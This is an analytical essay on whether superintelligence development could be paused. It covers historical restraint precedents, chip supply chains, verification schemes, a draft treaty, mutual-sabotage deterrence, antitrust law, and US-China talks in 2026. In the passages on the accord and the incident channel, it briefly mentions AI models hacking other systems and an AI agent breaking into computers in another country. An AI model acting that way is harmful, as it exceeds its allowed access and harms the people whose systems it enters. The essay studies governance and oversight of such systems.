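The cases differ in how large the expected prize is, how many actors could build the technology, how visible the work is, whether others can undo a breach, and how widely people fear the outcome.

| Case | Expected prize | Capable actors | Visibility of the work | Can a breach be undone? | Shared fear | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Large but distant | Many laboratories | High, with one main funder | People feared not | Strong among biologists, but brief | Seven-month pause, then rules |
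| Cloned and gene-edited babies | Small | Many clinics and laboratories | Low until a birth | Not for the child, but it needn't spread | Strong, largely ethical | Mostly held, with a known breach |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Large, but allies could offer protection | Dozens of states | Moderate | Sometimes | Strong | Nine arsenals |
| Geoengineering | Huge for the world, modest for each actor | Large countries, perhaps some companies | High at full scale | Mostly, by stopping | Strong among climate scientists | No deployment |
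| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Decisive, in both rivals' eyes | Two main rivals | Low inside the Soviet Union | Hardly | Strong, but distrust was stronger | Failed |
| Superintelligence | Perhaps decisive | About five leaders and a wider group behind them | High for data centres, low for methods | Perhaps not | Partial | Open |

Superintelligence has some things in common with the cases where restraint succeeded. A few companies own most of the world's AI computing power, which could give them, or a government that regulates them, the kind of leverage the NIH had over molecular biologists. AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better if powerful AI needs large facilities and equipment that is easy to track. At present it does, although outsiders can't easily tell what a data centre is computing.

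Scientists have the most influence early on, when a field is small and a few respected people can make a subject unacceptable. In the 1990s, working on strong AI could make a researcher look foolish, but thousands of people have since built careers on it.

In other ways the situation is closer to that of 1946. One country leads, its officials say they must keep the lead, and its rival has reason to see any proposal to stop as a proposal that it stay behind. Hatz cites the warning that rivals won't think a plan fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage. Amodei's combination of pacing and tighter chip controls has this problem, as the Chinese commentators in the *Global Times* noticed.

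Maas identifies traits that made it easier for a country to give up a technology on its own, including a long development period with no profitable product along the way, one institution in charge, and public aversion. Maas finds these traits weak or missing in AI. The lack of early profit may matter most. A state halfway to an atomic bomb has spent a fortune and has nothing to sell, whereas AI companies earn tens of billions of dollars from models that fall well short of superintelligence. AI therefore fits the situation Vinge described, in which each step pays for itself.

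The difficulty of undoing a breach should frighten developers into more restraint, but it also means that restraint has to work every time. AI Impacts points out that someone worried about nuclear waste would consider two power stations about twice as bad as one, while a single powerful AI might endanger the whole world. The world has coped with He Jiankui's breach and with nine nuclear powers, but it might not recover from a breach involving superintelligence.

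Grace thinks that if rivals shared enough fear of a technology, they would see nothing to gain by building it. She reasons that a machine that will probably destroy the world has no more economic value to its maker than one that nobody wants, so rivals need good information to leave it unbuilt, but they don't have to sacrifice anything. In her own simple game, as in Roussel and colleagues' model, a player should refuse to build if disaster is likely enough, even if its rival builds.

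Few people in power are that pessimistic. There has also been no event like Hiroshima to persuade them, since the Hugging Face attack frightened AI executives but killed no one.

### But no earlier technology promised so much

People who think superhuman AI is inevitable can accept all these cases and reply that none of these technologies promised as much as superintelligence does. A superintelligence might invent new medicines, weapons and industries faster than any rival could copy them, while nobody expected cloning people or dimming the sun to bring world domination. They can also argue that a company's decision to give up a marginal product tells us little about what a state would do if it believed its survival was at stake.

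The usual answer is that people also thought earlier technologies would be decisive. Maas says many people at the time saw technologies on his list as inevitable, and he warns against concluding in hindsight that those technologies could never have worked. Kennedy's forecast is good evidence for this. In 1963 it seemed natural that any state able to build the most powerful weapon in history would do so, but most of them didn't.

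Nuclear weapons are only a partial precedent for restraint. States that thought the weapons essential and had no reliable protector often built them, from the Soviet Union to North Korea, and the states that abstained did so after others already had the bomb. Missile defence is a better precedent. A working shield would have let one superpower attack the other without fear of retaliation. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against long-range missiles, and the agreement lasted thirty years. The two leading rivals both held back from a technology that each feared in the other's hands. But both also doubted that a shield would work against a large attack, and either could defeat one fairly cheaply by adding more warheads. A government that expects superintelligence to work does not have that reassurance.

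The record refutes the rule that competition always gets a powerful technology built. Human cloning has apparently been an exception for almost thirty years to Vinge's claim that forbidding an advance merely ensures that someone else gets it first. Anyone who argues that superintelligence is inevitable therefore has to show what makes it different.

The same cases can't show that restraint would last for superintelligence. Researchers picked them because restraint had occurred, most involved smaller prizes, and none combined a possibly decisive advantage with an already profitable product. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, supports efforts to restrain AI but thinks that halts of several decades would be hard to sustain, partly because new political leaders might pull out. The limit on missile defence ended this way in 2002, after President George W. Bush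 gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, saying that the treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against new threats. The United States, which had the best chance of building such defences, was then free to do so.

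## Could the few who matter agree to stop, and would it hold?

The treaty against missile defence lasted thirty years with only two members. An agreement to stop developing superintelligence could also start with two, the United States and China, but it would have to cover machines that private companies own and use for thousands of harmless purposes. People who say that AI can't be stopped now that it has begun usually doubt that rivals would sign one, or expect that somebody would secretly break it.

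### Who would have to agree?

In a dataset of large AI clusters that Epoch AI published in 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power and China about 15 percent. The ten developers compared earlier are all American or Chinese, counting London-based Google DeepMind as part of Google. The American and Chinese governments could therefore regulate almost everyone now working near the frontier.

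A few other countries matter because AI chips depend on companies based there. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips used for AI but has no factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of them, as well as the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the fast memory that these chips need. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML sold 44 of them in 2024, at roughly $200 million each.

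If Taiwan stopped TSMC from making AI chips, the supply of new ones would fall to a fraction of today's level. But the millions of chips already in use would keep working for years, so an agreement would have to cover those as well.

China is also trying to escape this bottleneck. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes AI chips for Huawei with older lithography machines, at higher cost. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which had not yet produced a working chip. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Scott Bessent as saying that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy while it built up its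 own industry, and was "probably many years behind". If he is right, a joint agreement could rely on the bottleneck for several more years. But each new American restriction gives China another reason to build a chip supply that no foreign government can cut off.

### What could inspectors check?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, assesses how well states could check each other's compliance with different kinds of AI agreement.

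| Agreement | Could states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Rules on what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

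They deliberately made the task hard by assuming that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms may quickly get much more out of the same chips, and that a treaty might have to cover secret work by armies and intelligence agencies.

Counting chips is the easiest part, because so few factories make them, but some still go missing. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A single cluster of 140,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks, but it would draw around 200 megawatts, so other countries would have a good chance of finding it. A cheat would do better to spread the chips over many small sites, so Harack and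 colleagues think inspectors would have to cover small data centres too.

Checking what the chips are doing requires the other side's cooperation. Suppose China wants to prove that one of its data centres hasn't trained a forbidden model. As the centre runs, trusted hardware produces cryptographic commitments to the code and data it uses. A commitment is a short string that reveals nothing about the data but lets anyone confirm later that the data hasn't changed. China then sends the full records to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together. Software there checks the records against the commitments, so China can't substitute false records. It also runs tests that the United States supplied. The Americans learn whether the work followed the rules but never see the model.

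Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce these commitments. Adding new features would take years, and nobody can fully inspect a finished chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about separate devices on the data centre's network, which don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so both sides could help make them. They think engineers might design and deploy them in as little as several months, but acknowledge many open questions about the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale.

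Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describes six layers of checks but cautions that several research problems need significant progress before states could verify compliance confidently. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for lessons in the methods of nuclear inspectors, who can search for enriched uranium and traces of the enrichment process after the fact. A chip carries no sign of what it calculated last month, so AI inspectors would need their equipment in place before anyone cheated.

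Harack and colleagues also point out that the most powerful graphics cards for gamers are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Excluding them would make an agreement much easier to run but leave a significant share of AI work uncovered. The schedule is also a problem, because five years of serious effort from mid-2025 would end in 2030, later than Demis Hassabis expects AGI, and no government has publicly started work on that scale.

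### A ban and a draft treaty

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence call to ban the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. None of the leading developers' chief executives had signed when the statement was published.

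The Institute also commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent favoured fast development with little regulation. The exact figures deserve some caution, because a campaigning organisation paid for the poll and few people had thought much about the question. But they do suggest that an American government that wanted a ban wouldn't face a hostile public. It is harder to say how many people would still support a ban after hearing that China might not comply.

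The statement doesn't specify what counts as superintelligence, who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how governments would enforce the ban. Scientists might also struggle to learn how to control a superintelligence without building something close to one.

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues on the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants development to stop, published a draft treaty that addresses some of these questions. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a registered facility that inspectors could monitor. At the rate assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to do 10²⁴ operations, so a secret group below the chip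 limit couldn't do much quickly with today's methods.

The draft treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. This ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a few people could work out a better training method in private and test it on 16 chips. Governments could interview researchers and reward whistleblowers, but couldn't inspect every conversation. Scher and colleagues think the treaty would be technically sufficient if it came into force today, but accept that the political will for it doesn't exist.

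Whether any such treaty would hold depends partly on its breakout time, the time a state would need to get the forbidden technology after leaving. If a ban left the big clusters running for ordinary customers, a state could start a huge training run almost at once, though it would still need time to catch up on any experiments it had actually stopped. Harack and colleagues note that the location of the hardware can affect how states see the risk of one of them leaving. Dismantling clusters, or putting some of them in countries that neither rival controls, would give the other states longer to respond. It would also cost much more, and both governments would have to give up machines they want for other things.

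### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain rivals without a treaty, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with spying and covert interference, then moving on to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. This threat would deter any state from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already roughly in this position, and suggest making it more stable by stating clearly how attacks would escalate and building data centres far from cities.

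One advantage of sabotage over a treaty is that rivals don't have to trust each other or sign anything. But Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that it would deter rivals as nuclear weapons do. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but a state may not know how far a rival's AI has advanced or which advance should trigger sabotage. Sabotage might also delay a rival only briefly. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them.

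Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence doesn't need certainty, since a government may hold back if it thinks rivals would probably notice and act. That's a reasonable answer to the problem of incomplete information, but it leaves open what should trigger action. One natural threshold is AI doing AI research without human help. A rival that waited until AI led 100 percent of the research might be too late, but one that bombed a data centre at 26 percent, the share Anthropic reported for August, would seem to be starting a war over ordinary software.

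The strategy of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang works only if each side leaves its most valuable data centres open to attack, so it also conflicts with efforts to make AI systems harder to disrupt. If the United States made its AI industry more resilient, as Frelinger and Mueller propose, China's threat to sabotage an American project would be less convincing, and the United States would have less to fear from racing.

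### Can companies agree among themselves?

American law makes it risky for competitors to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are very suspicious of deals between rivals to produce less or delay new products. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned its members from bidding against each other on price because cheap engineering could endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself could be dangerous and ruled against the society.

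Authorities have also acted against agreements to hold back a technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled by promising not to. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean exhaust better than the law required. Unlike those agreements, which harmed the public, an AI pause would be meant to protect it, although the engineers said they were protecting the public too.

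*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, suggests several ways for developers to stop together when one of their models shows dangerous abilities. In one version, they all hire the same auditor, whose tests determine when they all must pause. Alaga and Schuett say competition law is an obstacle to such schemes. Current officials don't seem eager to help. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that would give them an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Bessent has opposed the narrow waiver that Dario Amodei wanted.

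The law still lets each company slow down on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, and lets companies lobby the government together for a rule that binds them all. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give them some legal protection, so the United States could quickly remove much of the legal obstacle if it wanted to. OpenAI's proposal that developers agree to limit how intelligent their systems become would need such protection, or at least a promise that the government wouldn't sue.

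### Would better algorithms defeat a cap?

The main technical objection to a cap on training compute is that the same compute buys more capability every year. Suppose a cap holds training runs to a hundredth of the largest ones today. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *g* each year, developers regain the lost ground after

ln 100 / ln *g* years.

Tim Genewein put progress in training algorithms at a factor of three to six a year, which would offset a hundredfold cap in 4.2 years at the low end and 2.6 at the high end. Scher, who helped write the draft treaty, suggested in December 2025 that progress might be as fast as a factor of 60 a year for developers trying to match what a leading model can already do. That would offset the same cap in only 1.1 years.

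Developers who regained the lost ground would reach the capability of today's frontier, not superintelligence. Governments could also keep lowering the cap. If algorithms improved threefold a year, governments would have to cut the cap by two-thirds each year, and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. Sixteen H100s could do that many operations in about a week, so inspectors would have to look for clusters small enough to fit in an office.

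The best reply to the objection is that researchers measured these rates while spending on research was growing very fast. They find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and a strict cap would limit those too. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose research effort has been tripling every year. All the effort up to now is then equal to about 11 months of work at today's level. If efficiency also tripled each year, a hundredfold gain would take a hundred times the total effort so far, and with effort frozen at today's level that would take about 90 years. In general, the time is

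(100ᵇ − 1) / ln 3 years, where *b* = ln 3 / ln *g*.

| Past progress per year | Years to regain a hundredfold cut if progress continues | If research effort stays at today's level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 90 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 14 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The last column assumes that efficiency depends only on total research effort. That is at best roughly true, so 90 years isn't a forecast. But the column shows that the usual calculation could be wrong by a factor of twenty if past progress was slow, and only by a factor of two if it was fast.

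*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past improvement in algorithms came from methods that help mainly at large scale, and that small models had improved much more slowly. If so, a cap on training would hold longer than the usual rates of algorithmic progress imply. Scher's figure also includes progress by followers, who can learn from the published methods and outputs of better models. If nobody advanced the frontier, followers would eventually have nothing new to copy. But a treaty that capped training could fail fairly quickly if companies could still run as many AI agents as they liked to improve algorithms.

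Open-weight models cause a different problem, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. A treaty would leave almost all the open-weight models released before it took effect in circulation. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If a laboratory discovered that its newest model could do something disastrous, governments might have only that long before anyone could download a model with similar abilities. They could use that time to stop companies publishing such models, but only if China agreed, because Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models.

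### What governments have agreed so far

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026, and their governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) uses the new official term for AI, describing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about "risks and benefits related to SI", as quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese version, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither government promised to limit what its companies build. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that Trump said the same week that the United States would not be putting on the brakes.

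An incident channel needs more preparation than the announcement suggests. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. A likely example is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

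Three days after the dialogue became public, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of checks:

1. Controls that monitor models during training and use, for example to stop them hacking other systems.
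2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
3. An outside auditor.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that reviews the audits and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no formal means of enforcement, as Baker Botts notes, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also doesn't limit how fast the companies can improve their models. Microsoft and Amazon, which own much of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, didn't sign. Still, outside auditors with the right access could help with a stricter agreement later, since governments would need people who know how to check what a lab is doing.

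On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and their board committees will aim to have met. Outsiders will soon know whether the companies met these deadlines.

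Before the talks with China continued in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release, and that they should have "no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Shared tests could be useful even without a treaty, because two governments that disagree about how dangerous a model is will struggle to agree on when to stop.

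Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to Chinese state media, Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. Bessent announced afterwards that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a person involved. This goes further than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent said the new agreement would not affect the competition between the two countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes new friction over chips and reports that the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

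At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump said that AI had some bad elements that needed care, but rejected any global regulation and anything else that might restrain it, Interfax-Ukraine reported. The most specific promise the United States and China have made about AI concerns its military uses, where Harack and colleagues think compliance is hardest to check. They think the two countries could learn within a few years to verify rules on what data centres may compute, but Trump ruled out that kind of restraint.
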